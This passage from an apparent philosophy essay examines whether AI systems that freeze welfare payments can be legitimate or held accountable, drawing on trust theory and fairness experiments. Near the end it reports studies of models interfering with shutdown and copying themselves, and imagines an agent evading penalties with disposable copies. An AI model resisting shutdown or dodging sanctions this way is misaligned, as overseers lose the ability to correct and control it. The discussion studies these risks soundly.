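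Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools or the permission to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow it. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, is merely opaque, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS with warnings about its limits, but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost notes that this compromise works only while judges can still form their own opinion.

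Rost considers Raz's view the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government, since people can judge results without following the AI's reasoning. But a very capable authority could change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also influence the measures people use to judge it. People would then need an independent way to check whether those measures still reflected what they cared about, and the authority might be the only one able to do so.

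The payment system is nowhere near that point. An auditor could check 300 frozen cases and find out how many of the recipients had jobs. But a milder version of the problem can arise without any superior intelligence. Suppose that 200 of the 500 wrongly frozen recipients give up without complaining, and the agency counts their cases as correct freezes. Its records then show 300 wrongful freezes instead of 500, and a more discouraging complaints process would make the system look even more accurate. Even Raz's test therefore depends on an independent body with the power to investigate cases in which nobody complained.

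Rost anticipates the objection that he rigged the outcome by applying democratic standards to something that by definition exceeds all human minds. He replies that existing institutions get mixed verdicts under the same standards. That answers the charge that nothing could pass, but someone who judges governments purely by results could still reject the standards themselves. Rost responds that judging by results also requires someone able to judge them.

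### Authorities that few people can sanction

If premise 1 means that the people under an authority must be able to make it answer for its decisions and penalise it, many familiar authorities seem to fail it. In June 2010 the baseball umpire Jim Joyce wrongly called a runner safe in Detroit, which deprived the pitcher Armando Galarraga of a perfect game, meaning one in which no opposing batter reaches base. Galarraga could not penalise him, and the league let the call stand. After watching the replay, Joyce publicly admitted his mistake and apologised, so he answered for the call without any formal penalty. The league, not the players, assesses umpires and decides which of them work the most important games. Umpires are a fairly weak counterexample, though, because players choose to take part in the sport, whereas Hallam has no other income and can hardly opt out.

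Parents are a better test. A six-year-old did not choose her parents and cannot dismiss them. She can ask why she has to go to bed, and good parents will usually tell her, but their right to send her there does not depend on her ability to punish them. Mostly, other people hold parents to account. Relatives can object, social workers can investigate, and a court can remove a child from parents who abuse their position. Darwall allows for this when he says that anyone, as a representative of the moral community, can hold a wrongdoer responsible. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible if it requires that someone can hold the authority to account on behalf of those subject to it, even if those people cannot do so themselves.

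Judges with life tenure are a hard case for the other half of accountability, which is facing consequences. US federal judges keep their posts "during good behaviour", Congress cannot cut their pay, and litigants generally cannot sue them for damages over their rulings. Between 1789 and 2024 the Senate removed only eight. Yet these judges must still answer for their decisions. They hear both sides, usually in public, and give reasons for their important rulings, which a higher court can reverse. A reversal is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but the judge may suffer nothing worse than some embarrassment.

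This protection is deliberate. A judge who could lose her salary over an unpopular ruling would have a reason to favour whoever controlled it, so exposing her to more penalties could make her decisions less legitimate. She can still go to prison for taking a bribe. A defender of the accountability argument could therefore say that an authority must be liable to punishment for abusing its position, but not for every honest mistake. That is a more reasonable demand, but it changes what Hallam's case shows, because the freeze was an honest mistake, though "honest" may not be the right word for a software error.

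Constitutional courts face even less control from above. No higher national court can reverse the German Federal Constitutional Court, and its judges serve a single twelve-year term, so they have no reappointment to lose. They publish their reasons, including dissents. Later judges can depart from a ruling, and legislatures can sometimes amend the constitution in response. Americans did this in 1913, when the Sixteenth Amendment allowed the federal income tax that the Supreme Court had struck down in 1895. The justices who struck it down faced no penalty, but the public could read their reasons and eventually undo the decision.

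## What people accept in practice, and what trust adds

As a claim about behaviour, premise 1 predicts that people will resist an intervention unless they can hold whoever intervened to account. Most of the relevant experiments instead measure perceived legitimacy. Researchers describe a decision-maker in a short story, or vignette, and ask whether it is fair or appropriate for that decision-maker to decide. Far fewer experiments record what people do when a machine gives them an instruction, and in those, people obey more than their stated opinions would suggest.

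### Aversion to machine decisions

The best-known evidence of resistance comes from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018). The two psychologists ran nine studies with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for small tasks. In most of the studies, participants read that either a person or a computer would make a life-changing decision and rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5.

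The study closest to the work of a public agency concerned parole. Its 240 participants rated a committee of experts 3.42 on average and a supercomputer called CompNet 1.80, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. A good outcome reduced the aversion to a computer deciding but didn't remove it. Another 214 people read that a doctor or a computer had chosen a risky operation for an injured child, who then recovered completely. They rated the doctor 3.43 and the computer 2.71, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

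Bigman and Gray tested whether people object because machines lack a mind. They asked participants to rate each decision-maker's agency (its capacity to think and plan) and experience (its capacity to feel things like pain and fear). Agency in this sense is much less than moral agency. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. In the parole study, perceived agency accounted for about half of the gap between committee and computer, and perceived experience for about a tenth. In a study about a drone strike that killed four children, the proportions were roughly reversed, with experience accounting for two thirds. In the study of the successful operation, only agency had a reliable effect.

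This gives the accountability argument some indirect support, because a machine that feels nothing would not suffer from a penalty. But Bigman and Gray did not ask whether anyone could hold the machine to account, and participants who thought it a poor planner may have doubted its competence. When the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, its score for experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility rating hardly changed. They suspect that an emotional machine also unnerved people, which would have cancelled out any gain.

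A human appearance can also affect how people judge a machine, without making the machine more accountable. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human features, and judged a robot's moral choices more as they would a person's when the robot looked human.

Accuracy mattered in one of Bigman and Gray's tests but not in another. In the first, 201 people chose between a computer and a doctor who was right 75% of the time. Only 7% of those who read that the computer was equally accurate chose it, compared with 72% of those who read that it was right 95% of the time. In the other, 409 people each rated only one decision-maker, and the more accurate computer got no higher ratings than the average one. If the payment-freeze agency published its system's error rate next to the caseworkers',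 recipients might well prefer the system. But someone who first learns of the system from a letter about a frozen payment can't make that comparison.

### What makes a machine's decision seem fairer

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, measured perceived fairness in samples designed to represent the US population. In their first experiment, 1,710 people read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, release on bail or a lighter sentence, and always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that someone could follow how the decision-maker reached it. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and their ratings were 0.47 points lower when the algorithm decided than when the human did.

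A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. This was much smaller than the gap in the parole study, possibly because participants in every condition read that the decision-maker was highly accurate. The gap was not significantly larger when ten years in prison were at stake than when John wanted $2,500 back.

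In the second experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.30. Together these roughly equal the gap between the human judge and the algorithm, so people rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Hearings and interpretable decisions raised the human judge's rating by about as much, so the gap remains when the human judge provides them too. Comparing the algorithm with a human who provides neither may still be realistic for Denise Hallam, since a busy caseworker might also have frozen her payment without hearing from her.

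Surprisingly, the hearing helped even though John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. In the researchers' analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, the decision-maker's understanding of John's point of view for 12%, and his chance to speak for 2%. Most of the explained gap seems to come from doubts about whether the machine would do the job properly, rather than from a belief that only a moral agent may judge people. Someone with that belief would presumably object however accurate the machine was. However, about 30% of the gap remains unexplained, and the percentages depend on assumptions that the researchers say they cannot test.

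Reasons also help. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three decisions by public authorities, about moving an asylum seeker to another centre, allocating a nursery place and admitting a student to a master's course. Participants learned that a person or an automated system had decided, and saw one of five kinds of explanation:

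- no reasons at all
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria
- the criteria and how they applied to this person
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for this person to get another result

Reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings more than general criteria did. They also raised ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones, which narrowed the gap between the two and in some cases effectively closed it. Hallam would probably find a letter fairer if it mentioned that the agency had found a record of her working for a particular employer than if it only cited the regulations. She would also know what to dispute.

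The gap also appears in the most recent work. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The experiments added a hybrid procedure, in which a human judge sees an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. According to NJB's notice for a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly. The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap even when the judge's review was brief. It did so completely among white and conservative participants, but only partially among Black liberals.

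Chen and colleagues warn that this allows "human-washing," where a nominal human check makes a badly flawed system seem legitimate. The agency could probably make its freezes look fairer by having the supervisor approve each one with a click, but this wouldn't help Hallam if the supervisor clicked without looking at her employment record. Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, also warns that adding a human may increase perceived legitimacy even when it makes the decisions worse.

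People seem to care more about having a human in charge than about excluding the computer. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin come closer to testing accountability itself. In their 2022 vignette survey about public decisions, human oversight raised the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic decisions even when errors were likely. It helped most with weighty matters such as parole, policing and healthcare. In a companion study of decisions by companies, notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. A right of appeal helped when the outcome was bad, but it was not enough to make up for basing a decision on arbitrary or morally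 dubious factors, such as a person's race or the day of the week.

These results are probably the best evidence for premise 1 as a claim about behaviour, since people viewed a decision more favourably when someone could challenge it. But they were responding to the chance to have the decision corrected, which an appeal can offer even if the decision-maker bears no cost.

The older findings mostly hold, but some of the newer data are not very recent. Henning and Langenbach had a draft by May 2024, although Erasmus University Rotterdam lists the journal version under 2026. People who have since spent two years using much more capable systems might answer differently.

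### People who obey machines or prefer them

The evidence so far concerns what people say about someone else's case, but in 2013 Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba tested obedience directly. They asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, a deliberately dull task, supervised by either a human or a small humanoid robot. Whenever a participant tried to stop, the supervisor urged them to continue. Under the human, 86% of participants kept going to the end, compared with 46% under the robot. The robot had much less authority than the human, but nearly half of its group still obeyed something they could not hold accountable in any ordinary sense.

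In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first got visibly lost. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost.

Both experiments are small, and neither involves a penalty. Participants may also have assumed that the university would not let a robot hurt them, and so relied on an institution they could hold to account. Still, if people accepted direction only from accountable authorities, at least a few participants would probably have looked for another way out of the smoke.

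Speed cameras provide evidence on a larger scale. A 2010 Cochrane review of 35 studies found that cameras cut the proportion of drivers who were speeding by between 14% and 65%. This is weak evidence that drivers consider cameras legitimate, because those who object to them also slow down to avoid fines. People rejected cameras more openly in France during the yellow-vest protests. In January 2019 the interior minister reported that vandals had put almost 60% of the country's speed cameras out of action. But the protesters were mainly angry about taxes and the government, so the vandalism doesn't show that they objected to cameras for lacking moral agency.

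Compliance is an even poorer guide to acceptance in the payment-freeze case, since the system stops the money whether or not Hallam cooperates. Recipients who reject the system might instead appeal more often, complain to their representatives or stop telling the agency when their circumstances change. None of the experiments above measured anything like this.

Traffic enforcement also shows that some people prefer the machine. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested whether this preference depends on the race of the police officers who are the alternative. Their 394 American participants, 116 of them Black and 278 white, read an invented news story about a local government choosing between police officers and a red-light camera for a dangerous junction. Some saw a photograph of two Black officers, and others saw one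 of two white officers. Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a French summary of the study, reports that 59% of Black participants preferred the camera when the officers were white, compared with 43% when the officers were Black. The officers' race made no significant difference to white participants.

The groups were small, with fewer than 60 Black participants per photograph if the split was even. But their other answers suggest a reason, which is that a camera cannot search a car. Among Black participants who saw white officers, 36% ranked the likelihood of a search among the two most important factors in judging whether a police stop is fair, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers.

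Formally, a police officer is far more accountable than a camera, because an officer can explain a stop, face a complaint and lose the job. If premise 1 described how people behave, they should strongly prefer the officer, yet more than half of one group chose the camera. A defender of the premise could reply that many Black Americans doubt that the police will face consequences in practice, so neither option seems accountable to them. That is plausible, but it would mean they are choosing between two authorities they see as unaccountable on other grounds, such as the risk of discrimination.

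A larger survey, of 1,468 US adults, had similar results. Rutgers University's *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool to Limit Interactions With Police* reports that 83% of people who disapproved of racial profiling supported cameras, compared with 61% of the few who strongly approved of it. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?* reports that describing cameras as a way to reduce racial bias in encounters between drivers and police raised support, with an odds ratio of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.18). If 75% of people supported cameras without that description, about 85% would support them with it, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

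Some people would even give machines political power. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI system. Just over half of the Europeans were in favour, though most British respondents were against. It is hard to know how seriously people took the question, and some may only have wanted fewer politicians. Henning and Langenbach also mention studies in which people preferred automated decisions in university admissions and law enforcement. These results make the behavioural version of premise 1 very hard to defend as a general rule. People object to machines more often than not, but they object less, or even prefer the machine, when they distrust the humans who would otherwise decide.

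### Fair procedure and the wish to punish

In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler studied people's acceptance of human legal authorities. His team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. The study again relied on what people said, this time about their own conduct.

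Tyler looked more closely at 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, to find out what made them regard a procedure as fair. Their judgments depended on whether the authority tried to be fair and whether it was honest, ethical and unbiased. They also depended on whether people could put their case, whether the decision was a good one and whether mistakes could be corrected. Abiri, who builds on Tyler's work, summarises the findings in terms of explanations that convey neutrality, voice and respect, and recommends that people affected by AI decisions have an impartial review with published deadlines.

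Tyler's list does not include the power to punish the authority. The closest item is the opportunity to correct mistakes. If Hallam had been able to reach the supervisor on the first day and have her payment restored that afternoon, she would have had most of what Tyler's respondents wanted, without the system or the director suffering.

This is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it first appears, because Tyler was not testing whether people want to be able to punish officials. Someone who has never thought about punishing a judge may still behave respectfully in court partly because she takes it for granted that a corrupt judge would go to prison. To test this, researchers would have to tell some participants that the decision-maker faces a penalty for its mistakes and others that it does not. None of the experiments described here did so.

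Fair procedure also has a limit, which Abiri illustrates with Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board's reasoned opinions may convince users that Meta applies its rules less arbitrarily, but not that Meta should set them. Similarly, Hallam might be satisfied with how the agency handled her complaint and still ask who allowed it to automate freezes.

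People sometimes want to punish the machine itself. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review the evidence on this in *Till I can get my satisfaction* and find very little of it. The clearest results come from Gabriel Lima and colleagues, whose participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish the systems. Yet most were unwilling to let AI systems have property or independence, which the researchers considered necessary for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would deter an AI system or satisfy a wish for retribution, although they thought it might reform the system.

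People can act more punitively than they would on reflection. In a money-sharing game that Ungless and colleagues describe, people gave up part of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer that had treated them unfairly. Afterwards they acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. The stakes were trivial compared with losing a month's income, but participants did give up real money to punish the computer.

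Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied after the law has dealt with their case. They draw on the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that people cannot simply decide to be satisfied by seeing someone punished other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If she is right, disciplining the agency's director might leave Hallam as angry with the system as before. That would be a drawback of using such systems, and an agency should probably take it into account, but it would not show that the agency had failed to hold the right party responsible.

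### Trust and reliance

People often say that they would not "trust" an AI system to judge them. They may doubt that it works, or they may think it is not the sort of thing anyone can trust. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished reliance from trust in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). To rely on something is to count on it to behave in a certain way. To trust someone, on her account, is also to depend on that person's goodwill, which gives them the chance to do harm. Failed reliance leads to disappointment, but failed trust can also involve betrayal.

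Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that his neighbours reportedly set their clocks by it. If Kant had overslept, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they only relied on his habits and had not trusted him with anything. A friend who had promised to wake them for an important journey and decided not to bother would have betrayed them.

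Baier's account implies that present AI systems can be relied on but not trusted, because trust requires something that can have goodwill towards the person who trusts it, and these systems have neither goodwill nor ill will. It also implies that people who feel betrayed by a machine are mistaken. The philosopher Mark Ryan made a similar argument in 2020, adding that a trusted party must also be open to being held responsible. He accepted that an AI system can meet a thinner standard of trust, which requires only a confident prediction that the system will perform, but he thought this standard described reliance rather than trust.

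*Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025) applies the distinction to medicine. A frightened patient who entrusts herself to a doctor expects the doctor to notice her fear and take responsibility for what happens. A diagnostic system cannot recognise that anyone is depending on it, so Beger compares using it to placing a calculated bet. The bet can easily go wrong. He cites a clinical study in which health professionals often followed incorrect AI recommendations, even in high-risk cases, and another in which people trusted an AI system more after it made a mistake, provided that it offered a plausible reason, which need not be the true one.

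One could resist the argument by rejecting Baier's definition. The philosopher Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. On her view, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. This suits dealings with strangers better, because Hallam can trust a caseworker to follow the rules without believing the caseworker cares about her. But it doesn't obviously help the case for trusting the system, because someone would have to show that the software itself can undertake a commitment, rather than carry out one the agency has made.

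The more common reply is that people do not have to trust the machine itself. Beger reports the view that patients should trust the whole arrangement around a medical AI system, including the people who design, supervise and regulate it. It then matters most that "someone—somewhere—will stand behind the decisions being made". Hawley's account makes this easier to accept, because an agency can have commitments even if it has no feelings. For example, it can promise to pay eligible people on time and then break that promise.

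These two positions lead to different views of Hallam's freeze. If the system is only something to rely on, it makes sense to judge it like a smoke alarm, by how often it goes off for no reason, how often it misses a fire, and how quickly someone can reset it. People would then have reason to accept its decisions as long as its record was good, but resenting it would be inappropriate even if the record got worse.

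But the agency, not Hallam, chose to rely on the system, and she lost the money when that choice turned out badly. A householder who buys a cheap alarm takes the risk herself, but a landlord who installs one in a tenant's flat takes it on the tenant's behalf. The tenant may reasonably want more than the manufacturer's test results before agreeing.

If people's trust is in the agency, how it acted after the freeze matters more than the freeze itself. The mismatched employment record was a disappointment of a kind any large system will occasionally produce. Leaving Hallam without income for five weeks looks more like a betrayal, because the agency had made itself responsible for her benefit and did not respond when she depended on it. On this view, she could accept a machine that made occasional mistakes as long as officials reliably corrected them, and she could reject a very accurate one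 if the officials behind it had stopped caring whether it was wrong.

Neither kind of trust seems necessary for an intervention to be rightful. A motorist who distrusts a police officer may still accept a speeding fine because she knows she can contest it in court. Accountability is most useful where trust is missing, since people who trust an official completely have little reason to check on them. So even if Baier and Ryan are right that nobody can trust an AI system, showing that such a system can never rightly intervene would also require showing that nothing, including courts and appeals, could make up for the missing trust.

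Miller and Keiser's results also cast doubt on the idea that people simply transfer their trust in an institution to its machines. If they did, Black participants who distrusted the local police should have distrusted a camera run by the same local government. Instead, seeing white officers made them more favourable to the camera. They may have preferred it because it required less trust. Someone still decides where to put a red-light camera, but after that it records only whether a car crossed a line while the light was red, which leaves little room for prejudice. The agency's system learned what to look for from past cases, including any mistakes and prejudices the caseworkers brought to them. A recipient who would welcome the camera because it leaves little to human judgment therefore has less reason to welcome the system.

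## What it takes to bear a cost

Under premise 2, an authority must bear a cost if its answer fails, which means losing something that matters to it. A loss can matter to someone because they feel it, or in the sense that they will change their behaviour to avoid it, whether or not they feel anything. In a much weaker sense, a dead man's estate loses something when it pays his debts, because it then has less money. Whether an AI overseer could bear a cost depends on which kind of loss the premise requires, and that depends on what purpose the cost is meant to serve.

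### Five purposes of a penalty

Compensation requires the least of whoever bears the cost, because the payer only needs money. If a careless driver injures a cyclist and dies before the case reaches court, his estate can still pay her medical bills, even though it has no feelings and no behavior to change. Hallam needs someone to cover what her arrears cost her, and the payer can do that without regretting the freeze.

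Prevention, which criminologists call incapacitation, does not even require money. A court that takes away a drunk driver's licence protects other road users even if he does not mind losing it. The court only has to disqualify the right person, or the dangerous driver stays on the road. The agency could do much the same to its system by switching it off.

Reform requires a response, because it aims to change how the wrongdoer behaves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare training AI models to scolding a puppy that urinates indoors. The puppy may learn the rule its owner intended, or it may learn only to avoid the living room and still urinate in the bedroom. Puppies presumably learn partly because scolding is unpleasant. But the software company could improve the payment system by retraining it on Hallam's case without anyone having an unpleasant experience.

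Deterrence works before any loss occurs, through the prospect of one. The decision-maker must be able to foresee the loss and prefer to avoid it, but this preference need not involve feeling. For example, a chess program will give up a pawn to save its queen, though nobody thinks it dreads losing the queen.

Retribution means making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, so it seems to require that they feel the punishment. A fine that a billionaire never notices may raise money for his victims, but it hardly gives him what he deserves. The philosopher Joel Feinberg added that punishment expresses condemnation. If so, the wrongdoer must also be able to understand that condemnation.

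This is a problem for premise 3, because a puppy is not a moral agent, yet it can feel a loss and change its behaviour to avoid another. If bearing a cost just means losing something that matters, moral agents are not the only things that can do it, and premise 3 has to depend on answerability instead. A defender could insist that the cost must be retributive, meaning that the wrongdoer deserves it and understands it as condemnation. Only a moral agent could bear a cost like that. But premise 2 then becomes much harder to believe, because it would require retribution whenever an authority failed to justify itself. On most views, nobody deserves to suffer for an honest mistake like Hallam's freeze.

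### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave deterrence its standard mathematical form in 1968. Suppose an official can earn a $10,000 bonus by freezing a payment he knows is proper. He has a 20% chance of getting caught, and the penalty is $60,000. His expected loss is 0.2 × $60,000 = $12,000, which is $2,000 more than the bonus, so if he cares only about money, he will leave the payment alone. If the chance of getting caught fell to 15%, his expected loss would be $9,000, and he would freeze the payment.

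The calculation also assumes that he has $60,000. If he has only $40,000, and the law can take nothing else from him, he expects to lose $8,000 and the penalty no longer deters him. Courts can still threaten a penniless person with prison, because he can still lose his liberty. A system that owns nothing and has no preference about whether it keeps running has neither money nor liberty to lose, so even a $6 million penalty would not deter it.

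Now suppose that an AI agent does have $60,000, which it can spend on its own goals. It could make a copy of itself with an empty account, have the copy freeze the payment and pass on the bonus, and then delete the copy. Investigators would still trace the freeze to the copy one time in five, but they would find nothing to take. The original agent would expect to gain $10,000 and lose nothing. Restoring a system from a backup made before a penalty would also remove its reason for restraint if it avoids wrongful freezes only because it has a record of that penalty.

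Arbel and colleagues think a sanction that obstructs a system's goals can deter it even if it feels nothing, but only if the sanction falls on the right system. They illustrate the difficulty of identifying that system with a story set in 2030. An AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models to speed up a home's internet. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the agents have been routing traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection.

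The payment system is a simpler case, because it gets no bonus and had nothing to gain from Hallam's freeze. Penalties can still reduce honest mistakes if they give someone who can prevent those mistakes a reason to take care. Suppose a payroll check would cost the agency $60,000 a year and prevent 200 of the 500 wrongful freezes. If the agency must pay $400 for each wrongful freeze, the check saves it $80,000 in penalties, so the director has a good reason to introduce it. Taking the same $400 from an account in the system's name would achieve nothing, because the system does not decide whether to run a payroll check and its bank balance does not affect its decisions.

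### Whether a penalty can dissuade an artefact

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the framework for AI in bureaucracies, thinks this problem affects AI in general. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, Bryson (2018) answers, "We can't." She argues that the law exists mostly to dissuade people from doing wrong, and that compensating victims is secondary. Her example is the very large award to an elderly woman burned by McDonald's coffee. Bryson thinks the woman did not need that much money, but that a smaller sum would not have persuaded the company to serve cooler coffee.

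She thinks penalties work on people because people are social animals with a deep aversion to isolation and loss of power. Even a guppy can die of stress when alone. This aversion affects the whole animal. But engineers build software from separate modules, so a programmer could easily add "Don't put me in jail!" to a program without changing how the rest of it works.

Bryson imagines a robot fitted with a bomb that goes off after the robot has been alone for five minutes. Solitude would then be far more destructive to the robot than to a person, but would not necessarily motivate the robot to seek company. She asks which other part of a smartphone would know or care if someone installed the same device in it.

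The example shows that a threat deters only if it affects whatever makes the decisions. The example applies well to the payment system, which rates payments and has no plans that a shutdown would interrupt. It applies less well to AI agents that pursue a goal over many steps. Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability* (2026), cite more than 100,000 trials testing whether thirteen models would let themselves be shut down. Several interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and one did so in up to 97% of trials, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

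The prospect of a shutdown changed what the models did, which is all that deterrence requires, though this does not show that they minded. Bryson's 2018 remark that no existing AI objected to being turned off was about feelings and may well still be true, but it is out of date as a claim about behaviour. Still, these results are a reason to be wary of threatening AI systems with shutdown, because a system that acts to avoid a penalty may do so by disabling the means of imposing it.

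Bryson's second argument does not depend on psychology. If the law treated an AI system as a person that could pay its own fines, a company could hand risky work to the system and limit its losses to whatever the system owned. She warns that self-driving cars could become "new shell companies on wheels". In the payment-freeze case, the agency could set up its system as a legal person with $1,000 in the bank and refer Hallam to it. The system would bear the cost in the thin sense that an estate does, and Hallam would be worse off than if she could sue the agency.

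### Whether punishment has to hurt

In *Killer robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks whether anyone could hold an autonomous weapon responsible for a war crime. He grants that an intelligent machine might have something like desires and considers ways to frustrate them. An army could dock the machine's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. This might satisfy people's desire for revenge, but Sparrow does not think it would be punishment unless the machine suffered.

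He also thinks people must find the suffering morally compelling. A grieving relative who asked whether the machine had suffered enough would not be satisfied to hear that its gears needed oil, or that it had been unable to go online to play chess. If the machine later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Deleting the payment system because of Hallam's freeze would not pass this test. If the agency had deleted the wrong program, its staff might regret the expense, but nobody would think they owed the program an apology.

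Sparrow assumes, without arguing at length, that punishment requires suffering, though he says the most plausible theories of punishment agree. The assumption is reasonable if punishment is meant as retribution, but more doubtful if it is meant to reform. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes human guilt as partly a way of correcting errors, since other people's blame makes us reconsider bad choices. A robot with "machine guilt" could use criticism in the same way. That would be a reason to criticise it, but Sparrow could reply that useful criticism is not punishment and would mean little to the grieving relative.

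Sparrow thinks it is inappropriate to punish child soldiers, even though they can suffer, because they do not fully understand the moral significance of what they do or how the punishment relates to the crime. A fit subject for punishment therefore needs moral understanding as well as the capacity to suffer. Something with both would be close to a moral agent, so if "bearing a cost" means undergoing punishment in Sparrow's sense, premise 3 is probably true. But many costs that people want authorities to face, such as paying damages or losing a contract, are not punishments in this sense.

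### Sanctions that leave a lasting mark

Hu and Rong try to explain what sanctions require without relying on feelings at all. They argue that accountability depends on "consequence reception", which means that a sanction must durably change whatever produces the actor's future behaviour. This requires four things:

- a boundary, so that there is a definite thing for the sanction to harm
- accumulation, so that the effects of successive sanctions build up in one place
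- consolidation, which turns a single episode into a lasting change
- changed future action as a result

In their view, deterrence and reform need all four. Retribution needs at least a boundary and accumulation, because the punishment must fall on the one who acted. Incapacitation can work with little consolidation, since other people enforce the restriction.

Hu and Rong claim that today's language-model agents meet none of these conditions. An agent is a model plus its instructions, tools, memory and login credentials, and its operator can replace any of these. As evidence that agents lack a boundary, Hu and Rong cite a study in which simple attacks got past the safety training of leading models every time. Sanctions can't reliably accumulate in an agent's memory, because an operator can wipe it or move it to another agent, and two models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Consolidation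 fails because a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after its release. Telling the agent about a punishment only adds words to its prompt, and the effect disappears when someone deletes them.

The evidence about boundaries is the least convincing. Attackers can manipulate a model into acting against its training, but con artists manipulate people too, and we don't conclude that their victims lack boundaries. Copying and fixed weights are more serious obstacles. A company can retrain a model on its mistakes, but it can also go back to the old version.

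Hu and Rong define "pain" as the mechanism by which a continuing system records a consequence so that its future actions change. One of their arguments draws on experiments in which patients with damage to a part of the brain behind the forehead could explain the rules of a gambling game and predict what would happen, yet kept making choices that harmed them. Healthy people seem to get an anticipatory bodily signal that steers them away from such choices. This suggests that knowing about a bad outcome is not enough to make someone avoid it, but it does not show that whatever steers people away has to hurt.

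To see whether suffering matters in their account, suppose the agency keeps a single copy of its system, bans backups and has every confirmed error permanently change the system's settings. After Hallam's case, the system no longer freezes a payment based on one employment record. It now arguably meets all four conditions, and would do so whether it was in agony or felt nothing, so the account doesn't require felt suffering. If the system felt nothing, though, most people would say that it had learned from Hallam's case, but few would say that it had borne a cost.

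A sanction can also impose a cost without changing anyone's future behaviour. Suppose a court takes a corrupt official's life savings the day before he dies. He loses something that matters a great deal to him, although he has no future conduct to improve. Hu and Rong's four conditions describe well what it takes to learn from a sanction, but they do not seem necessary for bearing a cost.

They are probably too strict about deterrence as well. An official who has never paid a fine can be deterred by reading about fines in the staff handbook. In principle, a model with fixed weights could read about a penalty in its instructions and plan to avoid it, if the penalty threatened a goal it was pursuing at the time. The model would not need to retain anything from an earlier punishment, but someone would have to keep the warning in its instructions.

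### Correcting a machine instead of punishing it

Masley, who would rather reprogram computers than punish them, discusses a driverless Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals in the same distance, and many drive off before anyone can read their number plates. A Waymo has the company's name on it and cameras that record what happened. Engineers can look at the footage, change the software and keep the cars off the road in the meantime. By contrast, a first-time offender who kills someone while driving drunk in Florida may eventually get his licence back.

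This is a strong argument for reform and prevention, and it does not require the machine to feel or own anything. But correcting the software does not compensate the cat's owner, and Masley's example still depends on a company with something to lose. He points out that even minor bad publicity could cost Waymo a lot of money, which gives it a strong incentive to improve. The software is easy to correct, but the company corrects it partly to avoid that loss.

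Hallam's case shows what can happen without that incentive. The supervisor could have lifted her freeze in minutes, and the software company could have retrained the system the same week. But Hallam waited five weeks because nobody had a pressing reason to look for the system's mistakes.

### Giving a machine something to lose

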